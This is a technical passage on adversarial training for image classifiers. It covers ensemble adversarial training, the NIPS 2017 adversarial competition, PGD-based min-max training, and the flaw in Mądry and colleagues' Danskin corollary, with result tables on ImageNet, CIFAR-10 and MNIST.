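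The cause of the collapse is less settled than its symptoms. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which gives a particular output whenever a hidden pattern appears in the input. On this view, FGSM's single step restricts the directions of its changes so much that they act like the hidden pattern. This revives part of the variety explanation, and it is compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner experiment, since an attack with several steps can reach many different corners. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss.

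Simple limits on the weights have not reliably prevented this collapse in robustness. In the backdoor study, a network trained with a standard penalty on large weights still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping unusually large weights worked better, but training remained unstable and the network could still lose its robustness at any point.

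## Ensemble adversarial training, May 2017

One-step training failed in 2017 because the network in training also determined how strong its own training examples were. Ensemble adversarial training removes most of that influence. Tramèr and colleagues computed many of the examples on other, already trained networks whose parameters stayed fixed. Updates to the new network can make its own gradients misleading but don't affect the gradients of the fixed networks, so the new network can lower its loss on their examples only by classifying them correctly.

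The method relies on transfer, because a change computed on an outside network helps training only if it also tends to fool the new network. Such a change usually does less damage than the best white-box change, but its strength does not decline during training. Tramèr and colleagues considered two other ways to avoid the degenerate minimum. Many-step attacks such as PGD give stronger examples but take a lot of computation. A second network could learn to generate the examples, but it would probably need careful tuning to keep either network from overpowering the other.

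"Ensemble" here refers to the outside networks, which are used only to supply training examples, rather than to the usual group of models that vote on an answer. The finished defence is a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

### The algorithm, batch by batch

On ImageNet, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 labelled photographs.
2. Pick a source network at random from a list that contains the outside networks and the network in training.
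3. Compute Step-LL changes on the source network for half of the photographs, and replace those eight with their altered versions.
4. Update the new network on the mixed batch, using the true labels. Leave the outside networks as they are.

Suppose the new network is an Inception v3 and the two outside networks are an ordinary Inception v3 trained earlier and a 50-layer ResNet, another common design. The list then has three entries, including the new network, and each supplies the adversarial examples for about a third of the batches. Over 3,000 batches, the new network is trained on 48,000 images. Half of them are unaltered, and each source supplies about 8,000 of the rest. The new network supplies about a third of the adversarial examples, or a sixth of all images. Adding a third outside network would cut the new network's share of the adversarial examples to about a quarter.

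In principle, a training step can take less computation than in one-step training. The outside networks never change, so their gradients for the whole training set need computing only once. With two outside networks, only every third batch needs a fresh adversarial gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to halve the batch size from 32 to 16. Inception v3 also took longer to converge, needing 280 passes through the data compared with 187 in one-step training. They attributed this to the harder examples and the smaller batches.

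The MNIST code that Tramèr and colleagues released also chooses the source network at random, but differs in some details. It uses FGSM and computes the perturbation using the source network's predicted label to avoid label leaking. It keeps every original image, attacks a copy of the whole batch, and gives equal weight to the losses on the original and attacked images.

### A bound on future attacks

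Training on adversarial examples from a few known networks is useful only if the robustness extends to attacks from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues used a theorem from domain adaptation to support the idea that it does. Domain adaptation studies models that are trained on one kind of data and then used on another, and here each kind is the set of images that a particular attack produces.

Let A₁ to A_k be the training attacks and B a future attack. Let R̂(h) be the average loss of network h on N training examples, with N/k from each training attack, and let R_B(h) be its expected loss under B. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out the unaltered images and the examples that the network computes on itself. With probability at least 1 − p, every network h in the class H of possible networks satisfies

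|R̂(h) − R_B(h)| ≤ disc(A₁…A_k, B) + 2·Rad_N(H) + O( √( ln(1/p) / N ) )

The last two terms are standard in learning theory. Rad_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily networks in the class can fit random noise, and both terms shrink as the number of training examples grows. More data does not shrink the discrepancy term, which measures how much the future attack differs from the training attacks:

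disc = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | P_Aᵢ( h₁ = h₂ ) − P_B( h₁ = h₂ ) |

For each training attack, any two networks in the class give the same label on some fraction of that attack's images and on some fraction of the future attack's images. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of networks, averaged over the training attacks. Roughly, it is small when the order of networks by robustness is the same under the future attack as under the training attacks.

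A much stronger attack can make the discrepancy so large that the bound is useless. Suppose two networks each classify 95% of the images from every training attack correctly, so they agree on at least 90% of them. If a new attack fools one network every time but the other still classifies 95% of the images correctly, they agree on at most 5% of the new images. The discrepancy is then at least 0.85, and the bound would allow a 5% training error rate to rise to 90% under the new attack. White-box attacks are a further problem because the theorem fixes B before training, while a white-box attacker computes the examples on the finished network.

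The guarantee may be weak even for milder attacks. The maximum covers every pair of networks in the class, including ones nobody would train. A class as flexible as Inception probably contains pairs that agree on one attack's images but disagree on another's, even when the attacks are fairly similar. Tramèr and colleagues judged stronger guarantees out of reach on ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

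### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks, one with two outside networks and one with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. They attacked the trained networks with adversarial examples made on three networks that had played no part in the training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks (FGSM, Step-LL, R+Step-LL, iterated FGSM and PGD) on each of these three and on all three jointly, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, and the last column gives the error rate under the most successful of the 20.

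| Network and training | Unaltered | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two outside networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three outside networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
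| Inception ResNet v2, two outside networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made both designs clearly more robust to transferred attacks. The worst attack raised Inception ResNet v2's error rate by only 6.8 points, from about 20% on unaltered photographs to 27.0%, compared with a rise of 14.7 points after one-step training. Relative to one-step training, ensemble training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2 and about 2 points for Inception v3.

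Ensemble adversarial training did not improve robustness to white-box iterated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues gave no separate figures but reported error rates similar to those of the one-step-trained Inception v3, which kept only 1.5% accuracy under iterated Step-LL. R+Step-LL, their attack with a random first step, was also about as effective as before.

The paper also tested an attacker who copies the defence. Adversarial examples computed on the Inception v3 trained with examples from three outside networks did not reliably fool the Inception v3 trained with examples from two. Plain FGSM training fails a similar test completely on CIFAR-10.

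The transfer tests were broad for 2017, but the strongest of the 20 attacks were plain FGSM. Iterated attacks transferred poorly, and attacking the three networks jointly worked no better than attacking one at a time. The 27.0% was therefore measured against attacks that had not been designed to transfer well, and later attacks designed for transfer did far better.

### Decoupling or diversity?

Ensemble training separates the adversarial examples from the network being trained, which Tramèr and colleagues call decoupling, and makes the examples more varied. They concluded that decoupling brings most of the benefit, mainly because going from two outside networks to three had little effect. The worst transfer error fell by only 0.6 points, which is within sampling error for 10,000 test images, while the white-box Step-LL error rose by 13.3 points.

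They attributed that rise to the smaller share of training examples that the network computed on itself. Another likely cause is that the white-box attack worked better. Step-LL reached 19% of an iterated attack's loss on an undefended network and 7% after one-step training, but 13% after training with two outside networks and 18% with three. With three, the network's gradients were almost as useful to a one-step attack as those of an undefended network. If so, the one-step-trained network's 26.6% error was misleadingly low, and part of the apparent loss of robustness comes from more accurate measurement.

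Another check suggested less gradient masking after ensemble training. On 500 images, Tramèr and colleagues counted how many harmful changes, all at right angles to one another, they could find using the network's gradient. For the one-step-trained Inception v3 at larger budgets, they found none for about 80% of images, but at least 90 for most of the others. After ensemble training, they found many for only a small fraction of images. Since the search relies on gradients, any remaining masking would still hide some harmful changes.

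The MNIST results mostly fit the emphasis on decoupling. Tramèr and colleagues trained four small network designs at a budget of 0.3 and ran 12 transfer attacks on each. The table gives the error rate under the most successful attack.

| MNIST design | One-step training | One outside network | Three outside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B, convolutional, drops random input pixels | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
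| C, convolutional | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D, fully connected | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

For designs A and C, a single outside network brought most of the gain. Design B gained less, but it had little gradient masking to begin with, probably because the randomly missing pixels already varied its training examples. Design D was also less prone to the degenerate minimum, because it is close to linear. A single outside network made it worse, and it improved only with three, which also cut its average error over the 12 attacks from 23.5% to 15.6%, so variety clearly mattered for this design.

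Neither dataset separates the effect of decoupling from that of variety, because adding outside networks always also reduced the share of examples from the network in training. On ImageNet, the outside networks all had ordinary training, so a third one may not have added much variety.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on PGD examples made from fixed public models, not from the network being trained. They found that a source model's training method mattered more than its design. Their CIFAR-10 defence used four source models: one trained normally, one against L∞ attacks, one against L2 attacks, and one to withstand image corruption. Leaving out the L2-trained source lowered accuracy under the worst transfer attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained source lowered it by 31.7. Using 24 sources instead of these four gained only about one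 point. Decoupling may be enough to avoid the degenerate minimum, but resisting a wide range of transfer attacks seems to require sources trained in different ways.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A defence's own designers may not find the best attack on it. In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Attack programs altered new ImageNet-style photographs within an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, and could not query the defences. Every defence then classified the images from every attack, and its score was its average accuracy.

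Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round in August, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy photographs, and the network classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly, so the average attack lowered its accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and the leading teams both computed white-box attacks on it and built defences around it. The winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), followed the combined gradient of eight networks, three of them ensemble-trained. In the final round, 107 defences faced 156 attacks.

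| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: learned denoiser before four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim: random resizing and padding before the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| erko: smoothing filter before several adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes before the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
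| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

All five entries contained ensemble-trained networks. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which used a denoiser to try to remove the adversarial change from the image, then averaged the outputs of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained.

The averages look impressive partly because many of the attacks were weak. Plain FGSM, a 2014 method that the organisers entered as a baseline, came 44th among the 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label. A real attacker would use the best attack available, so the worst-case column is more relevant.

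Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that entries with ensemble training did better in the worst case, citing Moraes's worst-case score of 53.6%, the highest of all 107 defences. The training alone can't explain this, since the same network without the random changes scored 1.9%, and the winner, which also contained ensemble-trained networks, scored 11.8%. Attackers had designed their attacks against the published network and did not know what other teams would put in front of it.

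A test in the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues shows how much difference this can make. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, computed an attack on a group of adversarially trained networks that included the released one. The released network misclassified 94.4% of the attacked images, and 30.6% when he first passed them through his smoothing filter. He had computed the attack without accounting for the filter, and he noted that new attacks with smoothed changes could fool such filters in as many as 50–60% of cases.

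The competition also gave an early sign that the original transfer tests had been too easy. Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack combined many small steps, random image distortions and seven source networks, including the released Inception ResNet v2. At 16/255 it fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks 62.8% and 58.1% of the time, although neither was among its sources. Tramèr and colleagues had measured worst transfer errors of 34.0% and 33.4% for the same networks at almost the same budget. The gap is large, though the comparison is not exact because Huang used different photographs and had an ensemble-trained network as a source. By March 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* reported an attack that fooled a set of top entries and official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

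### Is security against transfer a sensible goal?

Tramèr and colleagues agreed that white-box security is stronger and ideally preferable, but argued that security against attackers who cannot inspect the model is easier to reach and still a reasonable goal for deployed systems. If the classifier is part of a larger system, such as a self-driving car, the attacker may not even be able to send it test images and read its outputs. Training on iterated attacks had also brought no benefit on ImageNet in 2016, so the practical choice at that scale seemed to be between partial protection and none.

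"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" acknowledges a gap in the defence against attackers who can query the model. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and watching the scores change. The attacker can then run R+FGSM, which the defence does not stop.

Mądry and colleagues objected that training on transferred examples does not defend effectively against white-box attacks, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. They gave no measurements for this claim, but Tramèr and colleagues' own results support it. The two groups disagreed more about which attacker to plan for than about the facts.

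The objection matters even if transfer attacks are the only concern, because the defence depends on keeping the parameters secret. The released Inception ResNet v2 fell from first place to 56th in two months, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. Other defences and the attacks had improved in the meantime, but accuracy that low means the model had almost no protection against attackers who had the network itself.

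Researchers still study attackers who are limited to transfer attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, assumes full access to substitute models but no access to the target's parameters and no queries to it. Sitawarin and colleagues made the strongest recent case for defending against such attackers. They argued that white-box attacks require access and skill that real attackers seldom have, and that operators can hide a model's parameters and limit suspicious queries. Attackers can still easily download a public model, attack it and hope that the result transfers.

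Sitawarin and colleagues' network kept 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet under the worst of 264 transfer attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The best available network of the same design with white-box adversarial training kept 36.2%. On unaltered photographs, their network scored 78.6%, the white-box-trained network 63.0%, and an undefended network 80.4%. They had trained their network on PGD examples from only three public models. Its accuracy under those attacks was 70.6%, so most of the robustness carried over to attacks they had not trained it on. They suspect that the 264 attacks are more alike than researchers had assumed. That similarity would mean a low discrepancy, which would make the 2017 bound useful.

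White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' network to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for a network with white-box adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9% respectively. Their threat model is also narrower than Tramèr and colleagues', because they assume that the attacker cannot train a network, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' attacker knows the training procedure and can train a substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker probably could train a network and might get past the defence that way.

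## Min-max training, June 2017

Ensemble adversarial training leaves a network vulnerable to white-box attacks. A month after Tramèr and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues published a method designed to withstand them. Like one-step training, it computes adversarial examples on the network being trained, but it searches for each example over several gradient steps instead of taking just one. Small irregularities in the loss around an image are therefore less likely to send the search in the wrong direction.

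### The saddle-point problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss low on unaltered images. Min-max training looks for parameters that make it low on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set and E is the average over images x with true labels y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for a given image. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

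The inner maximisation is the attack, which varies the perturbation δ while the parameters θ stay fixed, and the outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem, because the middle of a saddle is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another. Since the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker picks a separate δ for each image after θ is settled. The formula therefore describes a white-box attacker.

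The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 on studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation have since spent decades studying decisions that must hold up under the worst values of uncertain data. Two papers from 2015 had already applied a version of the formula to neural networks, but both solved the inner problem as if the loss were linear, which leads to a one-step attack like FGSM. Mądry and colleagues treat most earlier defences as rough attempts at the same inner maximisation. On this view, training on examples from several sources is a more thorough attempt than training on FGSM examples alone.

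A low value of ρ would limit the success of every attack within S, including attacks not yet invented. When a classifier picks a wrong class, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.07, then at most about 10% of images could have an adversarial example in S. But ρ depends on the true maximum loss over S, which nobody can compute for a network of practical size, so the reliability of any such bound depends on how close PGD comes to that maximum.

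### One training step on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of each altered image, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
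3. If a value is now more than 8 from its original, move it back to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven gradient steps.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their true labels. Treat the alterations as fixed, and compute the gradient with respect to the parameters θ.
6. Move the parameters a small distance against that gradient.

For example, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the first gradient is positive, the attack raises it to 127. A second positive gradient would take it to 129, which the attack clips to 128. By then the other 3,071 values in the image have also moved, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative. If it has, and it stays negative, the remaining five steps take the value to 126, 124, 122, 120 and 118, and the network trains on 118. FGSM would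 have moved the value straight from 120 to 112 or 128.

The training attack's seven steps of 2 levels add up to 14, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at one edge can't quite reach the other. This slightly limits the training attack, and the 20-step attacks used in testing are stronger. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start anyway.

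The method trains only on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues had mixed altered and unaltered ones. Each batch needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the parameters, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. With the 40 attack steps used on MNIST, it takes about 41 times as much. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of the extra computation to the attack steps and proposes to avoid them. It argues that where a network behaves linearly, its local response to small changes already determines the most damaging direction.

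### Does PGD find the worst change?

The loss around an image has many separate peaks, and PGD's starting point determines which one it climbs. In principle, some peaks could be far higher than others, in which case a defender would learn very little from a single run.

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, against both an ordinary network and a min-max-trained one. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the min-max-trained networks.

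The runs reached many different peaks of similar height. The distances between the end points were close to those between random points in the perturbation set, and the angles between the perturbations were near 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues compared this with the common belief that, in ordinary training, a network's loss has many local minima that are about equally good.

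From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They described PGD as a "universal" first-order attack. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They thought it reasonable to limit their attacker to first-order methods because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses them.

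Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out much higher isolated peaks. Even 100,000 starting points cover very little of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches a certain high peak only if 20 particular pixels all start brighter than in the original image. About one random start in a million meets that condition (1 in 2²⁰), so 100,000 runs have about a 9% chance of including one. An attacker who chose starting points more cleverly might find the peak easily.

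Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs use the same loss and kind of step, so they can all fail for the same reason. On a defensively distilled network, where the gradients round to zero, every run would stay where it started and end with about the same very low loss. Other attacks, including transferred ones, did no better than PGD on the min-max-trained networks, which is better evidence against this kind of failure.

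PGD runs that reach similar losses can still lead to different classifications. On MNIST, the min-max-trained network classified 91.8% of images correctly after one 100-step run of PGD, but only 89.3% after 20 runs from different starting points. For about one image in 40, then, the attack's success depended on a small difference between loss peaks. The group's public leaderboard, *mnist challenge*, shows a similar gap for the released MNIST network, with 92.52% accuracy after a single run and 89.62% after 50.

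### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 of the training loop treats the alterations as fixed when it computes the gradient for the parameters, even though the worst alteration depends on those parameters. Mądry and colleagues justified this with a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that L has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the parameters move in a direction h:

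φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

Here δ* runs over the maximisers, meaning all the changes in S that reach the maximum loss. If there is only one maximiser, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that one altered image. Step 5 is then exactly right, because any movement of the worst change has no effect on φ for very small parameter changes.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for cases where several changes to the input maximise the loss. They wrote that if the gradient of the loss at any one of these maximisers is not zero, a small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Min-max training would then need to find only one worst change, no matter which.

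This corollary is false. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

Cevher, a co-author of the counterexample, gives a simple case in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). The model has one parameter x, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is xδ, so the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to x is 1, and training lowers x to, say, −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

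The original proof has a sign error. It sets h equal to the gradient at the chosen maximiser and shows that φ′(θ; h) is at least ‖h‖², which is positive, so a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. But a step in the opposite direction may not lower it, because a maximum over several functions can have a kink, like |x| at zero, where it rises on both sides.

In Cevher's example the model is already at its best point, so any step would make it worse. The same thing can happen to a model with room to improve. Suppose it has two parameters, a and b, and the attacker has just two allowed changes, A and B:

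- the loss under A is 1 + 3a + b;
- the loss under B is 1 − a + b.

At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient under A is (3, 1), so a training step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 sets a to −0.03 and b to −0.01. The loss under A falls to 0.90, but the loss under B rises to 1.02, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller learning rate would reduce the rise but not prevent it. Training on B first would raise the worst-case loss by the same amount. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

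### What survives in practice

In the example with A and B, change B is the only maximiser after the step on A, so the next attack finds B. Three steps on B lower the worst-case loss from 1.02 to 1.00, then 0.98, then 0.96. A single step can therefore raise the worst-case loss while several steps together lower it. This is probably part of why min-max training works despite the false corollary, but no theorem guarantees the same outcome for neural networks, which are far more complicated than two straight lines.

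Exact ties between maximisers must be rare in real networks, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. If the loss under A started at 1.001 instead of 1, Danskin's theorem would apply in its simple form, and a step on A would lower the worst-case loss, but only with a learning rate below 0.0005. Near-ties also seem to be common. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher points out that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate changes with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern with their 100,000 restarts. This pattern supports using PGD as an attack but undermines the corollary that was supposed to justify training on the changes PGD finds.

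Two other conditions of the theorem fail. It requires a continuous gradient, but most networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, but PGD finds a local peak. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version that allows for kinks but still requires at least one optimal change. If the change used isn't optimal, the computed gradient can even be zero, which stops training.

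Mądry and colleagues addressed the problem of local peaks by considering only the part of S in which the peak that PGD found is the highest. They argued that a training step then makes progress against an attacker confined to that part and lowers the loss at that particular adversarial example. The second claim is true but much weaker than the one they needed. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the new worst example after the update can have a higher loss than the old one had before it.

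The remaining evidence is experimental, and it is good. In Mądry and colleagues' training runs, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily on both datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training still gives good robustness, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

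Latorre and colleagues tried to improve on this with Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples and combines their gradients in the proportions that lower the worst-case loss fastest. In the example with A and B, DDi would mix one part of A's gradient with three parts of B's, giving a step that lowers b without changing a.

Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD training did, but only early in training and only for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the combination most people use. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Cevher concluded in the lecture that the lack of a guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

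Min-max training may also fail to converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves that, even for a linear classifier in a simple setting where a robust solution exists, training may never converge if the attacker and defender alternate best responses. Practical training takes many small steps instead of full best responses, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that it will fail to converge.

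### Should the attacker maximise cross-entropy?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) raised a different objection, which would apply even if PGD always found the true maximum. PGD maximises cross-entropy, but an attacker wants the classifier to make an error, and the change to the input with the highest cross-entropy need not cause one.

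Cevher's lecture illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One allowed change gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, with the dog first. The classifier gets the picture wrong, and the loss is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71. Another change gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The classifier is still right, but the loss is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the second change, even though only the first causes an error.

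With two classes this can't happen, because the classifier is wrong exactly when the true class's probability falls below ½. With ten classes, a correctly classified image can have a loss of almost ln 10 ≈ 2.3, while a misclassified one can have a loss just above 0.69. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the loss on a correctly classified image can approach 6.9.

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to using the same loss for the defender and the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A defender who makes cross-entropy small therefore makes the error small too, but an attacker who makes it large may not cause an error. They keep cross-entropy for the defender and have the attacker maximise the margin, Z(x + δ)ⱼ − Z(x + δ)ᵧ, which is the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the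 true class y. A positive margin means an error. Their attack, called BETA, maximises the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. Because the defender and attacker optimise different quantities, the game is not zero-sum.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues' wide one, at the same budget of 8/255. The table compares ten-step training with each attack. The "best" network is the version that did best on a held-out set of images during training, and the "last" is the version at the end of training.

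| Training attack | Unaltered, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | BETA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| BETA | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The objection is partly valid as a criticism of PGD tests. On the best PGD-trained network, accuracy was 43.6% under ten steps of BETA and 45.9% under 40 steps of PGD, so PGD had missed some errors. On the last PGD-trained network, however, PGD was slightly stronger than BETA.

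Robey and colleagues' work is less convincing as a criticism of PGD training. They call training on cross-entropy attacks "ineffective", but the best networks from both methods were about equally robust. BETA's clear advantage was that it avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines as training continues. This decline was more than six points with PGD training, but BETA's robust accuracy hardly fell at all. Stopping PGD training early gets most of the same benefit with much less computation, since BETA runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one.

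Mądry and colleagues had also attacked their networks with the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was slightly less effective than cross-entropy on both datasets. The mismatch Robey and colleagues describe is real, but it didn't make cross-entropy the weaker choice on these networks.

### Small networks collapse to one class

Even a perfect solution to the saddle-point problem may be a poor classifier, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss depends on what the network can represent. Mądry and colleagues studied this by training MNIST networks of increasing size. The smallest had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and each later network doubled these numbers.

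Under PGD training, the small networks ended up giving every image the same label. They had enough capacity to learn the digits from unaltered images, so the adversarial examples caused the failure. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. If every point grows into a small square that has to stay entirely on its own side, the boundary may need to wind between the squares, and a small network can't represent such a boundary.

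Minimising the worst-case loss can also lead to this collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that reads clean digits well but becomes confidently wrong under attack can have a much higher worst-case loss. If a small network can do no better than one of these two, ignoring the input gives the lowest worst-case loss.

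On CIFAR-10, they used the same simple and wide networks as in their FGSM experiments.

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, min-max | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, min-max | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Most of the robustness came from the training method, and extra width added only about two points of accuracy under 20-step PGD. Width helped more on unaltered images, where min-max training lowered the simple network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide network's by 7.9.

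Capacity may also help explain why Kurakin and colleagues saw no benefit from training on iterated attacks in 2016. They worked on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and twice the perturbation budget, where a robust boundary presumably must be far more complicated. Mądry and colleagues did not test ImageNet, so their success on two small datasets does not show whether iterated training would have worked there with a bigger network.

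### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 hidden units. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits and 6.4% of FGSM examples. The table gives the accuracy of the min-max-trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 and of the wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. In the transfer rows, the attacker computes the examples on another network with the same architecture.

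| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| White-box PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| White-box PGD with the C&W loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| FGSM, from a min-max-trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, from a min-max-trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
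| C&W loss, from a min-max-trained copy | 97.0% | 78.7% |
| FGSM, from an ordinary copy | not reported | 85.6% |
| PGD, from an ordinary copy | not reported | 86.0% |

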